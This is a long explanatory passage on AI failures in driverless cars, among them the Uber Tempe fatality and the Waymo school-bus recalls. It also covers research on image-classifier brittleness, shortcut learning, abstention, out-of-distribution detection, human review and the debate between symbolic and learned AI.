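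Mistakes don't always get this far. Radar may detect something the cameras missed, and the next sighting may correct a wrong label, depending on how the designers combined the stages.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the source of the timeline below.

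| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
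| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car's sensors worked. It had one lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its radar detected Herzberg when she was still about 110 metres away. The trouble began with the software, which discarded an object's earlier positions and treated it as new whenever the object's label changed. Herzberg's label changed repeatedly, and each time the software lost the positions it needed to calculate her speed.

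The software then assumed that the object had the usual goal for its new label. It expected a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane to follow that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was. Both assumptions were wrong because the object was a woman walking across the road.

The system never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. If the software had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, it might still have used her measured speed to predict her crossing.

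At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of an object it had classified as stationary. That would have been sensible if the object had been stationary, but Herzberg was walking to the right, and 0.3 seconds later the car had no room to pass her.

The system did not register an emergency until then, and its braking rules further delayed and limited its response. Uber's engineers feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they had built in a one-second pause before any emergency braking. The pause was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, although the system did not alert her during it. After the pause, the car would brake as hard as its rules allowed only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard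 would have made the crash less severe.

The rules limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and required it to build up gradually. Under these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it still had about 46 metres, so a correct prediction then could just have saved Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds, it had only about 21 metres left.

Uber's modified Volvo had its own automatic brakes, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The brakes would have prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

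The last safeguard was the operator, whose job was to watch the road. Cameras in the car showed that she looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It also noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk and that drugs may have impaired her judgement.

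Uber later changed the software so that an object kept its history when its label changed. According to Fortune (2019), the company said the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. However, it is easier to fix software for a crash whose details are known than for the next one. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash.

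Human drivers kill pedestrians too, thousands of them every year in the United States, many at night. But a driver who hits someone in the dark typically saw them too late or not at all. A person who had watched Herzberg for five seconds might have been unsure what she was, but would not have forgotten that she was moving each time they changed their mind.

### A white truck across the road

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove into the trailer of a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. The car was using Autopilot, which controls speed and steering while the driver supervises. Tesla said at the time that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky.

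The official investigation found a more basic cause. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), as quoted in the trade magazine ISHN, the car's system "was not designed to, and could not" identify a truck crossing its path. It might therefore have missed a truck of any colour.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, also examined the crash. It found that the automatic brakes gave no warning and did not engage, and that Brown did not brake or steer either. His last recorded action, less than two minutes earlier, was to raise the set speed to 74 mph. He had held the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, according to New Equipment Digest.

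A car that can steer itself along a highway can't necessarily recognise a truck blocking the road. Drivers may assume it can, because a person who can steer can also recognise the truck. In March 2019, another Tesla driver died in Delray Beach, Florida, when his car, with Autopilot on, hit a crossing truck (NTSB, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*).

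### Overturned buses and a pasted elephant

In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues rendered 30 computer models of familiar objects, including a school bus and a fire engine, from many angles. Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, recognised the objects well in their usual poses but misclassified them in about 97% of all the poses the researchers sampled.

That figure covers all the objects, though people sometimes quote it as the error rate for the school bus. It also isn't an error rate for traffic, where buses are rarely upside down or seen from underneath. But vehicles do sometimes overturn, and a driver must not misread one that has. The network labelled a real photograph of a school bus on its side as a snowplough, with 92% confidence. Rotating an object by only about ten degrees could also change a correct label to a wrong one.

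In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos tested object detectors, which mark and label the objects in a scene. They pasted a picture of an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. In some positions, the detector missed the elephant. It also stopped detecting some objects that were some distance from the elephant, and changed the label on one from chair to couch.

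A detector uses a large area around an object to help identify it, which is often useful. The result suggests that the networks had not learned to ignore surroundings irrelevant to an object's identity. But the paper gives examples, not an error rate, and the unnatural edges of a pasted picture may also disturb a network.

Later research suggests that people also find odd poses hard at first. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, found that people recognised such objects very well when they had enough time. Most networks and general-purpose models, except Gemini 1.5, did much worse. When people saw each picture only briefly, their accuracy fell to about the level of the networks, but they made different mistakes. People apparently need extra time to identify an object in an odd pose, while a standard image network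 processes every picture in the same fixed number of steps.

### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

Driving systems have improved a great deal since these studies and crashes. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers in ten US cities with nobody at the wheel. But in October 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation after one of its cars passed a stopped school bus. Drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing.

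According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had detected the buses and had stopped or begun to stop. But they also had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses, and an August 2025 software release had changed how they predicted what other road users were about to do. Some cars then calculated that they were in the bus's way and drove on.

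So the software recognised the bus but wrongly predicted what it would do. A human driver may ignore a school bus out of impatience or fail to notice it, but hardly anyone would stop for one correctly and then drive past its stop arm to get out of its way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 citations over about seven weeks but no collisions.

Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 incidents and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine.

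One of the Austin incidents had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the incident, which happened on the morning of 12 January. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus during the stop.

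Human drivers set a low standard for stopping for school buses. The national association of state school transport directors estimates that drivers illegally pass school buses more than 40 million times a school year. Waymo said it was confident that its cars did better than people, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). That may well be true, but citation counts can't show whether it is, because they depend on how many buses carry cameras.

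In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the correction was made. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

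### Floods, roadworks and fog

Other recent failures began at different stages of the chain. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross but drove on at reduced speed. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek and that crews recovered it four days later.

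Here the system detected the danger but responded wrongly. People make the same error. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention says that more than half of flood-related drownings happen when someone drives into dangerous water. This failure therefore doesn't belong among the errors no person would make, although it is harder to excuse in a car that had detected the danger than in a driver who misjudged the depth.

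The same spring, Waymo cars drove into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that the cars passed closure signs, cones and flashing lights. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the errors to a failure to recognise the construction zone, too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both.

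Seven of the 13 incidents happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day. One confused driver might follow the wrong line of cones, but seven strangers would seldom do it within hours of one another. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so a flaw in one car is likely to appear in all of them under the right conditions. Shared software also lets a company correct every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

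Tesla's driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving, relies on cameras alone, and sun glare, fog and dust can blind them. A driver must supervise the system, and the software is meant to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded an investigation of this feature to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian.

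In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system gave a warning only immediately before impact or not at all. It had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An update Tesla released after the pedestrian's death would have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects there were more such crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data made them hard to identify.

People also crash in fog and glare, but a driver dazzled by the sun normally knows she can't see and can slow down. A system that doesn't detect when it can't see has a similar fault to that of image networks that stay highly confident on unfamiliar pictures. Radar would probably have helped, as Jalopnik argues, because it works in fog. But Uber's car had both radar and lidar, and the extra sensors could not make up for software that discarded their measurements.

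### Do driverless cars crash less often than people?

The most careful comparison with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It compares Waymo's crashes, taken from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, with human crash records from the same cities, adjusted to match the types of road and vehicle.

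Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries, caused serious injuries or set off airbags over 56.7 million driverless miles. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower, with a margin of error from 87% to 99%. Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the eleven crash types studied.

Waymo employs the researchers and supplied the number of miles, but the crash reports are public, so outsiders can check much of the work. A study with the insurer Swiss Re, which counted liability claims instead of crash reports, also found large reductions. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026) reported Waymo's claim that, over 170 million miles of driving, its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, which means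 about 92% fewer such crashes.

Deaths are too rare for so firm a conclusion. If human drivers cause $r$ deaths per mile, a system exactly as safe as they are has a chance of

$$e^{-rm}$$

of driving $m$ miles without causing one. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used the US rate of the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate a system would need 275 million miles without a death to bring this chance down to 5%. After 170 million miles, it would still be about 16%, even with a perfect record.

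These results apply to Waymo's cars in the places where they drive, not to driverless cars in general. They also exclude illegal or dangerous actions that hurt nobody. None of the school-bus incidents in the recall report caused a collision, so they don't affect injury rates. A fleet can therefore crash less often than human drivers and still do things that a careful person would almost never do.

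Single crashes are hard to judge. In January 2026, for example, a girl ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. In a statement quoted by Blad, Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, based on its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

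If the model is right, the car reacted much better than a person could have. But there were other children and a crossing guard nearby, so a cautious driver might already have been going slower than 17 mph. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools.

### Does safe action require a model of the world?

According to Marcus and Davis, a machine that acts among people needs an internal model of its surroundings. It should represent objects as lasting things, predict the effects of its actions, and consider what people intend. Labeling the objects in view is not enough to provide such a model. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the street expects a child to follow, although no child is visible yet.

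The Tempe crash supports part of the argument. Experiments by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others suggest that infants a few months old already expect objects to move along continuous paths. Uber's software violated that expectation whenever it changed an object's label. But the software was more than a pattern-matcher. Engineers had given it categories, tracks and a typical goal for each kind of road user, and some of those rules were bad. Similarly, Waymo's cars passed school buses because they wrongly predicted what others would do. A built-in model is useful only if it is right, and hand-written models have the same limits as expert systems.

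Developers of learned driving systems reply that networks can build such models for themselves by learning to predict what happens next. They call the result a world model. If $s$ is a description of the present scene and $a$ a possible action, the model $g$ estimates the scene that would follow. The system can then compare actions without trying them, and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal $s^*$:

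$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \big\|g(s,a)-s^*\big\|$$

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a network to control robot arms. It first learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting hidden parts of each clip, then learned what a robot arm's movements do from less than 62 hours of recordings. The team tested it in two laboratories where it had received no training. Meta reported that the arms picked up unfamiliar objects and put them somewhere else in 65% to 80% of attempts.

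This is evidence that a network can learn some of the physics it needs from fairly little robot data, without anyone programming it in. But a household robot that dropped or misplaced every fourth cup would be useless. *IntPhys 2*, another test from Meta the same year, tested whether models could tell physically possible events in videos from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. Most models did no better than guessing, while people were right nearly every time.

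Waymo uses a world model to practise for rare events. In February 2026 it presented a simulator, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that can generate scenes its cars have hardly ever encountered, including a flooded street and an elephant on the road. Two months later, its cars drove into real floodwater in San Antonio. Nobody outside Waymo knows which scenes the cars' software had trained on, so this doesn't prove the method useless, but being able to simulate a flood doesn't ensure that a car will respond to one correctly. Waymo, the developer with the best-documented safety record, also says that its driving software passes along explicit objects and road features as well as learned lists of numbers, so it doesn't rely entirely on either approach.

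Robots that follow spoken or written instructions have a similar weakness to the image networks of 2018. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined models that use camera images and an instruction to control a simulated arm. Leading models completed about 95% of the tasks in a popular test. When the researchers modestly changed the camera's position or the arm's starting position, success fell below 30%.

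Rewording the instructions, by contrast, made little difference, and further tests suggested that this was because the models were largely ignoring them. A robot that ignores its instructions can still pass a test in which a familiar scene nearly always calls for the same task, but it would fail in a kitchen, where the same cup might need washing, filling or putting away.

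## Can the errors be engineered away, or must the design change?

A robot that ignores its instructions has usually trained on scenes that called for the same task every time. An engineer can fix this by adding scenes where the right task depends on the instruction. Such repairs keep the system's design and change its data, its training penalty or what happens to its answers. Some work well, but Marcus and Davis doubt that they will ever be enough, because most deal with errors that someone has already found.

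### Separating a disease from the patient's sex

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, a benchmark by Sarah Müller and Philipp Berens, compares ways to stop a network from relying on a confounder, here a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data without being a sign of it. One task was to find pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. The researchers selected training images so that nearly all patients with fluid were of one sex and nearly all those without it were of the other, which meant that sex predicted the diagnosis 95% of the time.

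The simplest remedy, rebalancing, repeats images of the rare combinations until sex no longer predicts the disease. Adversarial learning adds a second classifier that tries to work out the patient's sex from the network's internal numbers, and trains the network to make it fail. (This is different from adversarial training, the defence against tiny changes to a picture.) A further approach splits the internal numbers into a group $z_1$ for the disease and a group $z_2$ for sex, and penalises any statistical link between them:

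$$L=L_{\text{labels}}+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2)$$

Here $L_{\text{labels}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, $D$ measures how strongly the two groups depend on each other, and $\lambda$ sets how much $D$ counts. The benchmark tried several versions of $D$, including distance correlation and an estimate of mutual information. The table gives the AUC for pleural effusion on test images where sex and disease were unrelated and on images where their link in training was reversed. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could tell the patient's sex from the numbers meant for the disease. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

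| Method | Link removed | Link reversed | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial learning | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Without a remedy, the network did slightly worse than guessing when the link was reversed, because its shortcut then led to the wrong answer. Rebalancing alone recovered almost as much performance as the best methods did. But the numbers the rebalanced network used to predict the disease still contained a good deal of information about sex, which the AUC doesn't measure.

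The more elaborate methods helped more on retina scans, where the researchers added an artificial noise pattern as the confounder. With the link reversed, the AUC was 0.74 without a remedy, 0.90 with rebalancing, and 0.98 with both rebalancing and distance correlation.

All these methods require the confounder's value for each training image. Rebalancing also needs some examples of the rare combinations, because it works by repeating existing images. Müller and Berens tested one known confounder at a time, and they warn that a network deprived of one shortcut may switch to another. Their remedies also did little when the link in the training data was only moderately strong. On handwritten digits, with stroke thickness as the confounder, the remedies brought no substantial gain until more than 85% of the examples followed the link.

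### Correcting absurd answers afterwards

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates tried to correct a trained network's answers without changing the network. Their ResNet-50 had learned to recognise 37 breeds of cat and dog from 7,393 photographs. On 18,500 new photographs from the web, it got the breed wrong 4,280 times. In 1,843 of those cases, it mistook a cat for a dog or a dog for a cat, which the researchers count as a non-human error.

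Their pipeline has three stages:

1. The network gives a probability for every breed.
2. An error detector, built from decision trees, looks at these probabilities and judges whether the top answer is wrong.
3. If it seems wrong, a similar classifier judges whether the network has confused two breeds of one species or has picked the wrong species.

The system changes its answer only if the later stages flag the species as probably wrong. It then picks the most probable breed of the other species. For example, if the network gives Chihuahua 40% and Abyssinian cat 35%, and the later stages flag the species, the final answer becomes Abyssinian cat. These stages add less than 2% to the computing time.

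The researchers also tried the pipeline on skin lesions and prostate tissue, each divided into benign and malignant groups. It reduced errors between groups by 7.7% for the animals, 34.1% for the skin lesions and 12.6% for the prostate tissue.

| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cat called a dog | 848 | 705 |
| Dog called a cat | 995 | 997 |
| Benign skin lesion called malignant | 153 | 75 |
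| Malignant skin lesion called benign | 67 | 70 |
| Benign prostate tissue called malignant | 55 | 52 |
| Malignant prostate tissue called benign | 136 | 115 |

The largest improvement, 34.1%, came entirely from fewer false alarms, while the number of skin cancers called benign rose by three. On prostate tissue, the pipeline reduced missed cancers from 136 to 115, even though its error detector was barely better than chance there.

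Another comparison in the paper suggests that most of the gain on skin lesions could be achieved without any correction, by training the network only on the distinction that mattered, benign or malignant. The base network put 85.5% of the lesions in the right group, and the pipeline raised this to 90.4%. The same type of network, trained only on that distinction, reached 89.4%.

The later stages receive only the network's probabilities, which often look exactly the same for a confident mistake as for a confident right answer. If the network gives a cat and a dog the same list of probabilities, no rule based on that list can correct one answer and keep the other.

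Defining non-human errors by category also gives odd results. Calling a Chihuahua a Saint Bernard counts as human-like because both are dogs, while calling a blurred cat a dog counts as non-human even if most people would make the same mistake. Nobody showed these photographs to people, so the 7.7% is a reduction in species errors, and the reduction in errors no person would make could be larger or smaller. The researchers acknowledge that experts also have to define new groups for each task.

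### Letting a system decline to answer

Instead of correcting a doubtful answer, a system can withhold it and pass the case to a person. This is called abstention or selective prediction, and *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces the idea back to 1970. The reasoning is simple if the system is calibrated. When its confidence is $p$, answering has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{error}}$, so it should hand the case over when that exceeds the cost of a review, which means when

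$$p<1-\frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

If a mistake costs twenty times as much as a review, the system should answer only when it is at least 95% confident.

*A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* gives an example from breast cancer data. A system that answered every case was right 78.7% of the time. When it answered only the 70% of cases it was surest of, it was right 88.6% of the time, and when it answered only 30%, it was right 96.2% of the time. From these figures we can work out how hard the withheld cases were. If $a$ is the accuracy on all cases and $a_c$ the accuracy on the share $c$ that the system answers, its accuracy on the rest is

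$$\frac{a-c\,a_c}{1-c}=\frac{0.787-0.7\times 0.886}{0.3}\approx 0.56$$

The system was wrong on almost half of the 30% of cases it would pass on, so those cases would be worth a reviewer's time.

Letting a system decline to answer when its confidence is low works as long as its confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. Often it doesn't fall when the inputs differ from the training data. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models*, tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models still answered nearly every case. Neither adjusting their confidence with a single number nor combining several models solved this. A more cautious statistical method roughly halved the calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy)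 under severe cloud, but tripled it on clear pictures.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) also found that abstention became worse at picking out the cases a system would get wrong as the shift grew, in tests that included cancer images from an unfamiliar hospital system. But *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports that on pictures of the throat and gut, abstention based on a group of networks made the remaining answers more reliable even under shift. Clouds may be the harder test because they hide what the system has to classify, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

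Engineers can also train a system to decide when to defer. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025), two such systems at first deferred on the images they would have got wrong, but their choices soon got worse as they deferred more. One of them seemed to have learned a shortcut for deferring, so a learned safeguard can have the same fault as the system it protects.

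### Recognising an unfamiliar input

A system might do better to check whether an input resembles its training data. Many methods try to do this with a trained classifier, using either its confidence or the distance between the numbers it computes for the input and those it computes for the training examples. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither is reliable. Training a network to tell cats from dogs teaches it what distinguishes those two animals, but doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes them from aeroplanes. If an aeroplane happens to have a feature that the network uses to identify dogs, the network may confidently classify it as a dog.

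Researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A common distance method separated the dogs from the familiar pictures barely better than chance (an AUC of 0.537), because the network represented dogs much as it did cats. The researchers also tested 14 ImageNet models, setting the threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures passed as familiar. On average, methods based on the models' confidence also passed more than 60% of the unfamiliar pictures.

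Low confidence is also an unreliable sign that a picture is unfamiliar. Given an ordinary photograph of a desk and a lamp, a classifier may split its confidence between the two labels, even though it was trained on many pictures of both.

It may seem better to train a model of the familiar inputs and flag whatever it finds improbable. Li and colleagues show with a simple example why this can fail. Suppose that familiar inputs are numbers spread in a bell curve around 0, and unfamiliar ones are spread equally widely around 2. The numbers −2 and 2 are equally improbable among the familiar inputs. But the ratio of the two curves at $x$ is

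$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{unfamiliar})}{p(x\mid\text{familiar})}=e^{2x-2}$$

which is about 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2. A good detector would flag 2 and ignore −2, but it can't know this without knowing where the unfamiliar inputs come from.

Adding an "anything else" category has a similar weakness. The team trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice. Results improved slowly with larger models and more training pictures. Even in the largest model, the internal numbers for some unfamiliar pictures were too similar to those for familiar ones for any method to separate them.

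A hospital mostly wants to know whether an answer is wrong, not whether the scan is unusual. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect wrong answers from a system already in use. The system outlines the liver in CT scans with five networks, each trained on a different selection of the data. The most successful method measured how closely the networks' outlines agreed. On 400 scans mostly from the hospital's own records and 100 from elsewhere, it caught all 18 failures. Its AUC was 0.97 on the first group and 1.00 on the second, compared with 0.64 and 0.60 for ordinary confidence.

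The method probably worked so well partly because an outline contains much more information than a label. Two networks that agree on the label "liver" can still draw the organ's edge in different places, which signals that something is wrong. With only 18 failures, however, the true share of failures the method misses could be as high as about 15%. It also flagged about 46 good outlines along with the 13 bad ones in the first group. Setting the threshold took another 400 scans that a radiologist had checked, and Bennett and colleagues note that this might have to be repeated for a new version of the system.

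### What a human reviewer adds

Somebody has to review the cases a system passes on. Suppose the system makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases and passes on 1,000 cases that contain 120 of those errors. A reviewer who corrects 90% of the 120 removes 108 errors and leaves 92 in total. Of these, 80 are in cases the reviewer never saw, so a better reviewer could correct at most the other 12.

Dividing the work well between AI and people can still clearly improve results. In a Swedish trial that Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2023, an AI system scored the mammograms of about 40,000 women. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. The radiologists found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in a group of the same size whose mammograms all had two readers, and they did 44% fewer readings.

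But seeing a machine's answer can change a reviewer's answer. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced readers also fell, from about 82% to 46%.

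That is a reason to be cautious about the face study, in which people rejected nearly all the networks' false matches. Those participants didn't know what the networks had answered. A police officer usually sees a pair of faces because a system has matched them, and may be less inclined to reject the match. A correct review can also have no effect, as at Kenwood High School, where officials had cancelled the alert before the police came.

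### What Marcus and Davis would build in

None of these repairs gives a system a basis for selecting the intended rule. Marcus and Davis think a different design, one that combines learning with built-in knowledge of the world and symbolic reasoning that can use that knowledge, would provide that basis.

Symbolic reasoning works with rules that contain variables. The rule Marcus's 1997 networks failed to learn, copying a number, takes one line:

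$$\text{output}_i=\text{input}_i\quad\text{for every digit } i$$

Because $i$ can refer to any digit, the rule applies to the last digit just as it does to the others. The networks had separate weights for each digit, so they could not learn to copy a 1 in the last position from examples in which that digit was always 0.

An engineer could have fixed this error without a symbolic program by making all the digits share the same weights. Convolutional networks similarly share weights to detect the same pattern anywhere in an image. So designers of neural networks also build in assumptions, and the dispute is partly about how many and what kind. These assumptions can be wrong. Shared weights would have failed if the task had been to round every number down to an even one.

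A causal model adds information about what would happen if someone changed something. Take the invented hospitals A and B, with 1,000 scans each and pneumonia in 30% of A's scans and 1% of B's. A scan from A's machine has a 30% chance of showing pneumonia. But if all 2,000 patients had used A's machine, only 310 of them would have had pneumonia, or 15.5%:

$$P(\text{pneumonia}\mid\text{machine A})=0.30,\qquad P(\text{pneumonia}\mid do(\text{machine A}))=0.155$$

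The "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the machine instead of observing it. A system that encodes the fact that machines don't cause pneumonia has a basis for ignoring the machine when examining a patient's lungs.

It is hard to build causal knowledge into a system that starts from pixels. The data usually fit several causal models, so someone must choose among them. The researchers at Mount Sinai could have built in the fact that scanners don't cause pneumonia, but the system would also have had to identify which patterns in the image came from the scanner.

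### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building in human knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards by trial and error. Looking back over 70 years of AI, Sutton described how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had tried to program in what people know about the task. He argued that this helped at first, but that general methods that could use ever more computing power eventually did far better. He named two such methods, search and learning.

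The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Engineers design the networks, and the convolutional ones assume that an object looks the same wherever it appears. People also collect and label the data. Sutton's examples include search, a classic technique of symbolic AI, so his essay is more a case against hand-written knowledge of a subject than a case for neural networks alone.

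Sutton's examples also come from problems where data were plentiful. A Go program can generate as many practice games as its makers can pay for, and the rules determine who won each one. But more computing power can't produce real photographs of guns in a particular school's corridors. Where such data are scarce, Sutton's history is weaker evidence that learning alone will be enough.

In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, agreed with much of the criticism. They wrote that current systems need too many examples and cope with changed conditions much less well than people do. They also wanted the abilities that symbolic AI had aimed at, such as reasoning in steps and recombining pieces of knowledge, but they wanted neural networks to learn these and carry them out with lists of numbers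 instead of hand-written symbols.

The defenders of learning disagree about what current systems lack. Bengio has worked on networks that discover causes and effects. LeCun favours systems that learn a model of the world by predicting what they will observe, and Hinton has looked for ways to represent how parts make up a whole. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton objected that today's language models learn by imitating people and not from the results of their own actions.

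### What hybrid systems have achieved

Hybrid designs have had one of their clearest successes in geometry. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024, combines a language model with a program that uses fixed rules to derive every consequence of a set of facts. When the program gets stuck, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as a new point, and the program tries again. The program alone solved 14 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved 18 with hand-written advice on what to add, and 25 with the language model.

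In July 2024, a newer version and a second hybrid system reached silver-medal standard at that year's olympiad. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached gold-medal standard with general-purpose models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a separate program to check the logic. This fits Sutton's account well, because the hybrid design was ahead at first and more general learning then overtook it.

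A similar change took place on ARC, a set of puzzles that test whether a system can work out a new rule from a few examples. Each example is a pair of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one into the other. In 2020 the winner of a public contest solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, while deep learning did very poorly. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most capable models are now close to a perfect score on the original set. Even Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model, solved 80.6% of the public training puzzles, compared with about 60% for people on a first attempt. These puzzles have been public since 2019, so some may have been in the model's training data.

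Models now routinely handle most of the language examples in *Rebooting AI*. This progress and the results above count against the claim that learned systems need built-in concepts to reach such abilities. They count less against hybrid designs, because a program that follows valid rules of geometry can't make the invalid steps that can appear in a proof written in ordinary language.

LeGris and colleagues used a hybrid method to look for the mistaken rules behind people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles. A language model proposed small changes to a correct program, and the computer ran each changed program to see whether it produced exactly the same wrong answer. This explained 52.5% of people's wrong answers to the public training puzzles, while an exhaustive search through more than 16 million single-line changes explained only 25.8%. The language model made a much larger search practical,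 and running the programs removed its bad suggestions.

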